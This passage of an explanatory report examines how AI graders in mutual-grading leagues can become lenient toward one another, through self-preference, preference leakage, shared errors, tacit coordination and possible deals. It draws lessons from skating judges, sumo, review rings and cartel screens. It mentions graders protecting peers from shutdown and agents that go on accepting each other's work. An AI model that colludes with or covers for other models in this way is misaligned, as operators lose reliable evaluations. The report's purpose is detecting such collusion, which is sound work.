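In a league, however, the same habit could give other models a reason to be lenient, provided that the grader treats lenient partners sufficiently better than strict ones. Suppose A inflates B's grade 90% of the time after a lenient grade from B and 70% of the time after a strict one. In the repeated grading game, B would lose 4 points by being lenient and raise its chance of gaining 10 by only 20 percentage points, which is worth 2 points on average, so B does better by grading honestly. A grader that often inflates grades for strict and lenient partners alike is therefore bad at enforcing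 collusion, because its partners lose little by being strict.

### Graders that prefer their own writing

Many models favour their own answers when they grade them alongside others. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) attributes this to the probability that a language model assigns to every piece of text. A model tends to give more probable text higher grades, and its own writing is among the most probable text it can read. It could therefore favour its own work without recognising it.

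This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may pick its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing answers of about equal quality. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions and had two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each answer from 0 to 10. They counted two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

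They then measured how often each grader chose its own answer from an equal pair, and subtracted a baseline from pairs where neither answer was its own to correct for habits such as preferring whichever answer came first. They excluded any model that picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more, because a grader that guesses at random would look unbiased.

More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Asking graders to compare answers on one quality at a time, rather than give an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

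The finding about capable models should be read with some caution, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, which is more than the margin that defines a tie. When scores are this noisy and a strong model ties with a weak one, the strong model's answer is more likely to be better. A strong grader that picks its own answer may therefore be right more often than the method allows for, and a baseline that leaves out the grader's own answers may not correct for this. In support of the method, three human experts agreed with it about which pairs were equal in 79.8% of cases, even though the sample consisted of close calls.

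*Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other models as a standard for judging the answers. It found that the style of the answers and the data used in a grader's later training affected self-preference.

In a table of mutual grades, self-preference raises the scores on the diagonal, where each model grades itself. Most leagues leave those scores out. But if an operator enters two agents that run on the same underlying model, each is effectively grading its own writing when it grades the other, so the two will favour each other even with the diagonal left out.

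### Graders and the models they taught

Favouritism can also arise from training data. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, and the student picks up some of its teacher's style. If the teacher later grades the student, it may reward that style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a copy of a small model on each set of answers, which produced three students that differed only in their teacher. The students then competed in pairs, with their teachers as judges. For each student, Li and colleagues calculated

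(win rate with its own teacher judging − average win rate with both teachers judging) / average win rate.

The leakage score is the average of this figure for the two students. If each student wins 60% of contests when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average win rate is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave similar results. The near-zero score doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly, because if they like the same style, each could favour the other's student as much as its own.

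Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. The table gives average scores for GPT-4o, Gemini and models related to them.

| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
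| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Most of the favouritism remained when there was another model between the judge and the student. It increased with the share of the training data that came from the teacher, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small program trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the favouritism score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. Hiding the models' names would therefore not stop this favouritism, though it could disrupt a deal between graders that cannot recognise each other's style.

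The leakage score shows that two judges disagree but not which is wrong, so Li and colleagues also used pairs of answers that people had already judged, where one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They compared how often the judge wrongly preferred the student's answer with how often it wrongly preferred the other one. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it this time, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points.

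Preference leakage can look much like a deal between two models. If B learned from A's answers, A is likely to favour B's style, and B may favour A's style for the same reason. The grades they give each other then rise, while their grades for other models stay normal. An auditor may miss this innocent explanation because developers rarely say which models' answers they trained on. Two models trained on a third model's answers could favour each other in the same way, even if their developers had no contact.

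The pattern could also build up in schemes that train models on one another's best answers, such as the panel method of Hernandez and colleagues. As the models grow more alike, each would grade the others' answers more highly. Grades would then rise from round to round, as they might if the models were learning to collude. The size of the effect depends on the type of training, however. The leakage score was 23.6% when the students copied the teachers' answers directly, but only 5.2% when the teachers chose between pairs of answers they had not written. The panel method also trains on choices between answers, so its models may become biased more slowly.

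### Faulty work that most graders accept

Graders that favour nobody can still be lenient because they miss faults. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was right. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the faulty feedback. Models that ranked highly at other tasks were not reliably better at this one. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of faulty feedback (53.5%) but recognised the smallest share of correct feedback (83.8%).

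The effect on a model's grade depends on how good its work is. If a share p of the work is correct, and graders accept 96% of correct work and 75% of faulty work, the share they accept is

0.96p + 0.75(1 − p).

| Work that is correct | Work that graders accept | Leniency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.9% | 3.9 points |
| 75% | 90.8% | 15.8 points |
| 60% | 87.6% | 27.6 points |

In this example, the graders treat every model alike, yet the weakest receives seven times as much leniency as the strongest. Two weak models that grade each other will show a lot of mutual leniency, while two strong ones will show hardly any. An auditor who compared the grades with the truth might conclude that the weak models had formed a pact. Claude and Qwen in the League of LLMs could be an example of this.

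The same arithmetic shrinks a 30-point gap in quality between models to a gap of about 6 points in their grades. A group of such graders may therefore look as though they have agreed to give one another about 90.

A majority vote does little to fix this. Suppose each of the 14 graders catches a quarter of faulty feedback, independently of the others. At least eight of them will flag a faulty piece only about 1% of the time, but at least four will flag it 48% of the time. Four or more will almost never flag correct feedback. The researchers found that rejecting any feedback flagged by at least four graders cut the largest error in estimating a model's quality to 2.8 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for a majority vote. A statistical correction based on human marks for five of the models cut it to 1.2 points, but the marking took about 200 hours.

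### Do models make the same mistakes?

Low detection rates don't show whether graders miss the same faults. If each grader misses a different three-quarters of them, a panel would catch far more than any one grader, but if they all miss the same ones, adding graders won't catch any more.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of overlapping mistakes called CAPA. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy:

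CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 83% of the time, CAPA is 0.18/0.35, or about 0.5. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final answer. Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

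Shared errors seem to be common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the largest and most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

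Shared mistakes make two evaluators about equally lenient towards each other. Suppose A and B get the same 20 of 100 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to 12 of them. If each grades by comparing the other's answers with its own, each gives the other 92 when both deserve 80. The grades must be equal because both count the same matching answers. An auditor could easily mistake this for a fair exchange of favours.

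Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, questions how much of the overlap comes from similarities between models, since models may fail together just because some questions are hard. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498, which looks like a lot of shared error, but the median correlation between models' remaining errors was about zero after Zinner adjusted for each question's difficulty. A newer test of ten systems still found a small positive link between models from different families.

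The adjustment measures difficulty by how many models fail, so if every model learned the same false fact, questions about it would count as hard and the adjustment would remove the kind of shared error that an operator needs to know about. Zinner's result is still useful for spotting favouritism between particular pairs. Before treating two graders' overlapping mistakes as specific to that pair, an auditor should check whether other models made the same mistakes on the same tasks.

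Zinner also found that models that failed together were hardly more likely to come from the same developer, but Kim and colleagues did find such a link. Both studies suggest that choosing graders from different companies does not guarantee independent grades.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the problem. Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each of which 100 people had also answered. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

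n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0.44 among nine judges reduces them to two effective votes. At that correlation, a thousand judges would provide fewer than 2.3 effective votes.

### Reviewers that read each other's reviews

Panels often let graders discuss the work before settling on a score, in the hope that they will correct one another. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested this on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Up to eight models from different families reviewed each paper, read the authors' reply and discussed it. The researchers compared the models with the human reviewers at every stage.

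Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the humans agreed with one another. But a panel of eight models was only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. All eight together missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read each other's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to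 conform, but none both restored the reviewers' independence and improved the panel's scores.

Human ratings can be wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. The models may therefore have been right in some of the cases that Wei and colleagues counted as errors, and the count of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for problems that only they had found. That could explain why the models disagreed with people, but it would not make the eight models' opinions independent of one another.

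There is also evidence that AI reviewers can be wrong in the same direction. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to a major conference in 2026 and found that the AI reviewers agreed with one another too much, both about the same paper and across different papers. It also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could raise its scores significantly, which is consistent with graders rewarding writing that sounds like a language model, whoever did the research.

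An operator who records grades before and after a discussion will see the grades for each piece of work move closer together, with some graders giving up a strict grade to match the rest. Pressure from lenient graders on a strict one would produce the same pattern. A simple precaution is to record each grader's grade before it sees any others. If the grades then converge without becoming more accurate, the operator can use the original ones.

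### Matching choices without a message

Models can also make the same choice without seeing each other's work. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, using games that players win only by choosing the same option without communicating. People often manage this by choosing an option that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100 when asked for a number between 1 and 100. Economists call such an option a focal point.

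The researchers measured success by the chance that two randomly chosen players had picked the same option. With n players, of whom m₁ chose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, this is

[m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

If seven out of ten players choose the same one of four options and the other three each choose a different remaining option, the chance that any two players match is 42/90, or 47%. Players choosing at random would match about 25% of the time.

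Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had already answered. When told simply to pick an option, the models chose the same one more often than people did. When told to coordinate, people matched about as often as the models on the Amsterdam questions and clearly more often on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched much more often than mixed groups, because their answers varied less. More reasoning didn't help, which suggests the models were matching by habit more than by working out what the others would do.

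Such matches can easily occur in grading, where much work could reasonably earn anything from 75 to 90 and copies of one model may all settle on 85. Their rows in the table would then be nearly identical, as if they had agreed on a mark. (Copies bidding in the same auction could match in a similar way.) The shared mark need not be generous, though. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose middle options, and graders with the same habit would give middling marks to good and bad work alike.

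Matching is more of a concern when graders gain from it. An operator that rewards graders for agreeing would reward copies of one model for being similar, whether or not they had read the work. In a repeated game, focal points could also help graders choose among the many collusive patterns the theory allows. If the same lenient pattern were obvious to two copies, they would not have to discuss it. In another of the games, two players each proposed how to divide a set of disks and lost points for every disk they disagreed about. With human partners, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple cooperative strategy that gave each disk to the nearest player. Models can thus sometimes coordinate even when their interests partly conflict.

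Some of these matches are easy to break because they depend on the graders seeing the options in the same order. GPT-oss-120B, for example, often ended a long chain of reasoning by choosing the first option on the list. An operator can therefore show each grader the answers in a different order and check whether the grades still match. If they do, the graders may be responding to the work itself or to some feature of it that stands out to all of them.

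## Field records: people who rate one another

People traded favourable ratings long before language models graded anything, and investigators have caught some of them. The records show how a deal changes ratings and how hard it can be to tell a deal from ordinary favouritism, even with years of data.

### Judges who trade votes

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, five figure skating judges placed a Russian pair first, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge said her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later retracted this. Two skating judges can trade favours by marking up skaters from each other's countries, even though judges don't rate one another.

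*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) explains how to separate such trades from national bias. A Russian judge shows national bias by giving a Russian skater higher marks than the rest of the panel does for the same performance. Evidence of trading comes from the other judges' marks, for example if a French judge gives a Russian skater higher marks when a Russian is also on the panel. A French taste for Russian skating can't explain that difference, because the judge would have the same taste with or without a Russian on the panel.

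In 16 events from 2000 to 2002, skaters with a compatriot on the panel got higher marks from the other judges too. The compatriot added about three times as much as each other judge, but a panel of nine has eight other judges, so together they supplied 8/11 of the benefit, or about 73%.

Ski jumping has national bias without vote trading. Science Norway reports that Russian judges gave their compatriots 0.22 points more than other judges did, which is large when the standard deviation of the marks for a single jump is 0.3. But *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) found that the other four judges slightly lowered their marks for a jumper with a compatriot on the panel, which cancelled the advantage. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (2022) covered seven later seasons and found no significant change in the other judges' marks in either direction. Judge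 selection may explain part of the contrast with skating. Ski jumping's international federation picked the least biased judges for events like the Olympics, while national skating federations picked the most biased.

Newer data weaken the case for vote trading in skating. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, analysed 23,254 performances from ten seasons. The evidence that judges favour one another's compatriots became much weaker once they controlled for each performance's likely quality, using details such as the skater's past results and choreographer. The comparison spans different events, and a skater may perform better at those where a compatriot is judging. Zitzewitz had some evidence against this explanation, because the points for a programme's difficulty, which follow a formula, did not rise when a compatriot was on the panel. Trading may also have declined since 2002.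 Any remaining extra marks could be courtesy to a colleague.

Liu and Shen have firmer evidence that national bias is partly strategic. In some competitions, a random draw decides the skating order. Judges favoured compatriots more when those skaters went early, before anyone could tell how much help they would need. A judge's taste can't depend on a random draw, so at least a fifth of the average favour must have another cause. Judges also marked down rivals who skated after their compatriot, but only while the compatriot still had a chance of a good placement. An auditor of AI graders in a league should therefore look for harsh grades as well as lenient ones.

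### Hiding the judges and dropping extreme marks

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It argued that judges could then break a deal in secret, much as Stigler expected cartel members to cut prices in secret. Yet the total benefit of having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20%, though the rise was not statistically significant. Panels had also grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have reduced each judge's influence.

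Anonymity also kept outsiders who might have exposed biased judges from seeing each judge's marks, and prevented Zitzewitz from separating national bias from vote trading. Trading may therefore have fallen while national bias rose. Some trading probably continued, though. Under the scoring system that followed, a compatriot on the skater's panel added 0.39 points to the judges' marks, and a compatriot judging another discipline at the same event added 0.09. National bias can't explain the second figure directly, because that judge never marked the skater. The union ended anonymous judging in 2016.

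Another common reform is to drop the highest and lowest marks before averaging. A biased judge can still raise the average, but by less. Suppose six judges would honestly give 84, 85, 86, 86, 87 and 88. Dropping the extremes leaves an average of 86. If one of the judges who would have given 86 gives 95 instead, the 95 is dropped, but the 88 now counts and the average rises to 86.5. Without trimming, it would have risen to 87.5.

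Trimming may also change how judges behave. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores in freeski halfpipe, which began trimming in the 2018/19 season. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.43 points more than other judges did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards, they gave compatriots 0.10 points less than other judges did in men's events and 0.21 more in women's. Dropped scores appear crossed out in the published results, which may embarrass a judge who favours a compatriot too obviously. The panels also grew, and an automatic alert for unusual scores was added a season later, so trimming may not explain the whole change.

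Skating also trims marks, but Liu and Shen found that trimming removes only a small part of a typical bias. They randomly redrew the judging panels for the 2026 Winter Olympics under the official rules and estimated the new scores. A different couple won the ice dance title in 45% to 57% of the redraws. Trimming is even less useful against collusion, because if several graders inflate the same work, most of their grades still count.

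### Buyers and sellers on eBay

On eBay, buyers and sellers once could rate each other after every sale, and each could see the other's rating immediately. A buyer who complained therefore risked a bad rating in return. More than 99% of ratings were positive, but many traders left no rating.

Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, treated missing ratings as information. Suppose 80 of 100 sales go well and 20 go badly. If buyers rate 70% of the good sales but only 5% of the bad ones, they leave 56 positive ratings and one negative. The record is then 98% positive, although only 80% of the sales went well. They estimated how often traders stayed silent after good and bad sales, and concluded that trading was riskier than the ratings suggested. They also found signs that traders reciprocated both good and bad ratings.

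This kind of leniency doesn't require anyone to give an inflated rating. An AI grader that can decline to grade could be lenient in the same way by not grading bad work, so an operator should count missing grades or require a grade for everything.

eBay changed its rules in steps. In 2007 it added detailed ratings that only buyers could give and that sellers saw only as averages. In 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, used laboratory markets to compare one-sided ratings with a blind system, in which neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted theirs. Changing the flow of information in these ways made ratings more accurate and trade more efficient.

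Blind ratings suit eBay because most buyers and sellers rarely trade with each other again. Even with blind ratings, two AI graders that mark each other's work every week could retaliate a week later, unless the operator also hides past grades.

### Wrestlers who repay a win

A professional sumo wrestler in the top divisions fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Eight wins usually bring promotion and seven bring demotion, so the eighth win is worth far more than any other. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses therefore has far more at stake in the last bout than an opponent who already has eight wins.

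In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt (2002) looked for signs that such opponents lose on purpose. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight. In tournaments from 1989 to 2000, only 12.2% finished with seven, while 26.0% finished with eight.

Wrestlers who won a bout when they needed one more win lost more often than expected the next time they met the same opponent. Extra effort could explain the first result but not the later losses. A lasting difference in skill can't explain those losses either, but they make sense if the wrestlers were repaying a favour.

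Other patterns fit the theory of repeated games. Wrestlers who needed a win got one more often against opponents they had met many times, and less often in the last year of their careers, when they had little time left to return favours. The match-rigging also disappeared during periods of greater media scrutiny.

The results could not show whether wrestlers had discussed these favours. In 2011, police found text messages in which wrestlers arranged the outcomes of bouts, so at least some of the collusion was explicit. The results might have looked much the same if each wrestler had merely understood that favours would be repaid.

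### Reviewers who form rings

Academic reviewing is closer to mutual grading because the reviewers are often authors themselves. Littman (2021), in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research*, described groups whose members shared the titles of their submissions, bid to review one another's papers and praised them. In July 2026, the organisers of the AI conference AAAI-27 reported evidence that reviewers had coordinated their bids outside the conference system. They barred pairs of reviewers from handling each other's papers and warned that confirmed offenders could have their papers rejected or be banned for several years.

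Since nobody has a complete list of real rings, researchers test detection methods on rings they plant themselves. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, borrowed an idea from Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, in which a bidder's payment depends on how the outcome would change without that bidder. They removed a suspected group's reviews and checked whether fewer of the group's papers would be accepted and whether other papers' scores would rise. A third test measured how much reviewers disagreed about the group's papers. They repeated each test on 200 random groups of the same size and flagged the suspects only if at most one random group had an equally extreme result.

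The researchers used papers and scores from a 2021 conference, but assigned reviewers at random because the real reviewers' identities were secret. They then planted rings of 2 to 150 members who were 2.5 times as likely as chance to receive one another's papers. All three tests combined reliably detected most kinds of ring with about 20 or more members, with a false positive rate below 1%.

Rings that scored outsiders harshly were much easier to find. The test for harshness caught them at about 20 members, while the test for inflated scores needed about 50. However, the harshness test could not detect a ring that only inflated its own members' scores. Mutual leniency between two or three graders would be much harder to detect than these figures suggest.

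An organiser also has to know which group to test. Rabinovitz and colleagues grouped reviewers by field and institution, searched for suspicious members, and produced a broad list and a strict one. The broad list contained about 80% of the ring, but only about 55% of the people on it were colluders. For larger rings, more than 90% of the people on the strict list were colluders, but it contained only about a fifth of the ring. With small rings, the broad list still had about 150 names, so if the ring had ten members, at least 140 of the people listed would be innocent.

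### Simulated conferences with known colluders

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, tested detection at an earlier stage, using only reviewers' bids. They gave language models the research profiles of 140 real people and had them bid on and review 100 invented papers. They told some models to collude in rings of two or three, while the rest reviewed honestly. They also ran the same conference with every model honest, which nobody can do with a real conference.

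When all reviewers were honest, 28% to 30% of the target papers had a reviewer whom the rings would have chosen. Collusion raised that share to between 72% and 77%. Colluders scored these papers about two points higher, on a scale from 1 to 10, than honest reviewers did. Yet the average score across the conference rose only from 4.34 to 4.47 with about 18 colluders, and to 4.72 with about 47. An auditor who watched only the average could easily miss the smaller group.

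The table shows how well several methods found the colluders. "When honest" is the number of those same people that the method flagged in the honest conference.

| Method | 18 colluders: found / flagged | When honest | 47 colluders: found / flagged | When honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest dense group, all positive bids | 16 / 89 | 17 | 42 / 77 | 43 |
| Reviewers bidding on the same papers, all positive bids | 15 / 97 | 13 | 41 / 101 | 36 |
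| Unusual mutual bidding, all positive bids | 2.0 / 15.0 | 2.0 | 12.3 / 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Unusual mutual bidding, strongest bids only | 3.2 / 4.2 | 2.0 | 5.9 / 7.4 | 4.0 |

The first method flagged 16 of the 18 colluders, but it flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers in all, and it flagged 17 of the same 18 people when they were honest. They stood out because they worked in similar fields and naturally bid on one another's papers. Using only the strongest bids made the flags more accurate but missed most of the colluders, and choosing those bids required some knowledge of how the rings operated.

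These results come from one honest conference and two with colluders, so the exact counts may not generalise. The third method found 12 colluders among 47, but it found just as many of them when there was no collusion to detect. Without the honest conference for comparison, the 12 would look like evidence that the method had detected collusion.

### Which patterns to look for among AI graders

In both skating and sumo, favours depended on the stakes. An auditor could check whether AI graders are most lenient when a peer is close to losing its place in a league. Such leniency would be weak evidence of a deal, and so would a change in grading under scrutiny, because graders that protect peers from shutdown can show both patterns without a deal.

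Repayment is more informative, but it is harder to see in grades than in sumo. A wrestler who receives a favour wins now and loses later, whereas a lenient grade and its repayment are both high grades, so a steady exchange looks like two models that prefer each other's style. An auditor could look instead for occasional favours, such as model A raising model B's grade when B is near the cutoff and B doing the same for A some weeks later. The auditor would also need to check whether B helps A less when A has not helped B, because a grader that was only protecting A would help either way.

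The skating comparison is easier to use. An operator can choose at random which models grade in each round, tell every grader which others are grading, and check whether B gives A's work higher grades when A is also grading. If B favours A's style or shares its blind spots, B should be lenient in both kinds of round. The operator can use the same piece of work both times, provided B has no memory of it, so that its quality doesn't vary between rounds as a skater's form might. This test could miss a long-term deal in which B raises A's grades in one round and A returns the favour in a later one.

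The operator can also test for collusion by hiding the grades B gives A's work, while still letting A see which work is B's. If A had been lenient in return for high grades, its leniency should eventually fade, while a preference for B's style should remain. Continued leniency doesn't rule out earlier collusion, since the agents in Cahyono's experiments kept accepting each other's work after the reward had stopped.

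Methods that compare a suspected group with random groups are riskier to apply to AI evaluators, because they work best when innocent graders judge mostly independently. Researchers in the same field share some interests, which was enough to interfere with the methods that used bids, but copies of one model share nearly everything they have learned. Three copies that prefer the same style could stand out from random groups as much as a colluding ring would, even if they never responded to one another. It is better to compare the three copies' grades with those they give when they have no memory of past grades and no stake in the grades they receive. Operators can run this comparison, which has no equivalent for conference organisers because they cannot rerun a conference with honest reviewers.

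Most leagues also have too few models for a comparison with random groups. Eight models form only 28 pairs, so a random draw has a 1 in 28 chance of picking the suspected pair itself. Even the most extreme pair would have a p-value of about 3.6%, above the 1% threshold that Rabinovitz and colleagues used. A league needs at least 15 models, which form 105 pairs, to get below 1%. Adding copies of models already in the league would increase the number of pairs, but the copies would not be independent graders.

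## Cartel screens: how they work and how often they are right

Competition authorities face much the same problem as conference organisers, but they can test their methods on known cartels. Their main tool is the screen, a statistic computed from ordinary records, such as prices or bids, to flag patterns worth investigating.

A flag from a screen is only a reason to look closer. In *Detecting Cartels* (2004), Harrington separates screening from verification, which tries to rule out innocent explanations, and from prosecution, which has to persuade a court. The case against South Africa's cement cartel went through all three stages. *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, by Harrington and Imhof, reports that a screen gave the authorities enough evidence for a surprise inspection. Cartel members then applied for leniency, and convictions followed.

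### Structural and behavioural screens

A structural screen looks for markets where collusion would be easy, with few sellers, near-identical products and stable demand. A behavioural screen looks for signs in prices, bids or market shares that collusion is already happening. Pachnou and Westrik (2022) use this division in *Data screening tools in competition investigations*, a note for the OECD, and add that authorities mostly use screens to start investigations or to decide which cases to pursue first.

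Harrington doubts that structural screens work well. Cartels are rare, so even among markets that look ideal for collusion, most probably have none. Two copies of one model that grade each other every week would also look ideal, whether or not they collude. The Dutch authority reportedly uncovered a shrimp cartel with a structural screen, but Harrington had heard that the Dutch economy might be full of cartels, which would make any flag there more likely to be right.

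A high price is not a reliable sign of collusion either, because it can also come from patents, distinctive products or customers' difficulty comparing prices. A sudden jump in price that costs and demand can't explain is more suspicious.

### Prices that barely move

Cartel members have to coordinate before they change a price, so they tend to change it less often than competitors would. One can measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the price divided by its average.

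Abrantes-Metz and colleagues (2006) calculated the coefficient of variation for a cartel that sold frozen perch. While the cartel operated, the average price was 3.54 and the standard deviation was 0.078, so the coefficient was 2.2%. Afterwards, the average fell to 2.97 and the standard deviation rose to 0.283, so the coefficient was 9.5%. The coefficient for costs rose only from 15.8% to 22.1%, so costs alone don't explain why prices became four times as variable.

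It is hard to say how low a coefficient of variation must be to suggest collusion. Harrington and Imhof report average coefficients for groups of firms bidding for public contracts in three countries. Colluding groups averaged 3.4 in Switzerland, 10.1 in Italy and 1.1 in Japan, while competing groups averaged 6.8, 30.7 and 3.2. A cutoff of 5 would separate typical colluding groups from typical competing ones in Switzerland, but it would miss the typical Italian cartel and flag typical Japanese competitors.

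### Bids that should be unrelated

When firms bid for a contract in sealed envelopes, some of what determines their bids is public, such as how far each firm is from the site. Bajari and Ye (2003) modelled each firm's bid, as a ratio of the engineers' cost estimate, roughly as

bid of firm i = βᵢ × (public facts) + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is the part that the public facts don't explain. Competition then implies two things. The unexplained parts of two firms' bids should be uncorrelated (conditional independence), and firms should respond in the same way to the same facts, so that βᵢ = βⱼ (exchangeability).

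They tested this on 138 contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Four of 23 pairs of firms failed the test of independence, though only about one would be expected to fail by chance at the 5% level. Three of those four pairs rarely bid against each other, which left firms 2 and 4 as suspects. Firms 2 and 5 failed the test of exchangeability.

At the verification stage, Bajari and Ye concluded that the firms were almost certainly competing, even though the firms' history made the flags plausible. Firm 2 had been convicted of rigging bids in the 1980s, and firms 4 and 5 had paid damages for colluding with it. Bajari and Ye calculated the profit margins implied by competition and by each suspected cartel, then compared them with the margins that industry experts thought plausible. The experts put the highest margins at about 15%. The competitive model came closest, at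 24%, while the two cartel models implied 34% and 58%. Harrington points out that the experts may have inferred margins from the bids by assuming competition, which would bias the comparison.

A cartel can also pass both tests. If its members work out their competitive bids and all raise them by the same percentage, the unexplained parts of the bids stay uncorrelated and the firms still respond alike to public facts.

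### Phantom bids

Many bidding cartels choose a winner in advance and have the other members submit higher bids that are meant to lose. Porter and Zona (1993) looked for these phantom bids in 116 auctions for highway work in New York State. They already had five suspects. One had been convicted of rigging an earlier auction, and the other four had been named as its co-conspirators.

An honest loser's bid reflects its costs, just as the winner's does, whereas a phantom bid only has to be higher than the chosen winner's. Porter and Zona therefore modelled the order of the bids. The chance that firm i makes the lowest bid is

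exp(βZᵢ) / [exp(βZ₁) + exp(βZ₂) + … + exp(βZₙ)],

where Zᵢ describes things that affect the firm's costs, such as its backlog of work. Applied to the remaining firms, the same formula gives the chance of coming second, then third, and so on. If every bid is genuine, the lowest bids and the losing bids should give about the same estimate of β.

The two estimates agreed for the firms nobody suspected but clearly differed for the five suspects. This contrast makes it less likely that the model was wrong, though that inference depends on the unsuspected firms having been honest.

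Porter and Zona later found a stranger pattern in bids to supply milk to schools around Cincinnati. Two of the three accused dairies had confessed to rigging bids. Two of the three bid less for schools farther from their plants, even though delivery cost more. The dairies probably colluded near home and had to compete with outsiders farther away.

### Breaks in the price series

Prices can change abruptly when a cartel forms or collapses. Mexico's largest public health provider paid high, stable prices for insulin until a cartel of drug suppliers collapsed. Prices then became much lower and more variable, a change that is obvious on a simple chart.

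When the change is less obvious, a Chow test can check whether prices followed a different pattern before and after a given date. The date has to come from something other than the prices, such as the founding of a trade association, because an analyst who picks it by looking for a jump in those prices will find false breaks too often. Alternatively, the analyst can test every possible date, take the largest test statistic, and compare it with a stricter threshold.

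Some cartels alternate between high and low prices. In 123 of 139 road-paving auctions in Japan, the winning bid was between 91% and 95% of the maximum allowed. In the other 16, it was equal to the minimum allowed. No winning bid was between 85% and 91% of the maximum. Either the cartel sometimes failed to agree, or it cut prices when outsiders took part.

Green and Porter's theory predicts that cartels switch between collusion and price wars, and a railway cartel from the 1880s provided a test. The cartel was legal, so it left good records. Porter (1983) found that prices fell by about 40% during its price wars. Ellison (1994) estimated that collusion had a 97.5% chance of continuing into the next period, while a price war had a 6.7% chance of giving way to collusion. These estimates imply that collusion would last 40 periods on average and a price war 15. The evidence was mixed on whether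 signs of cheating set off the wars, as the theory predicts.

### Bids no competitor would make

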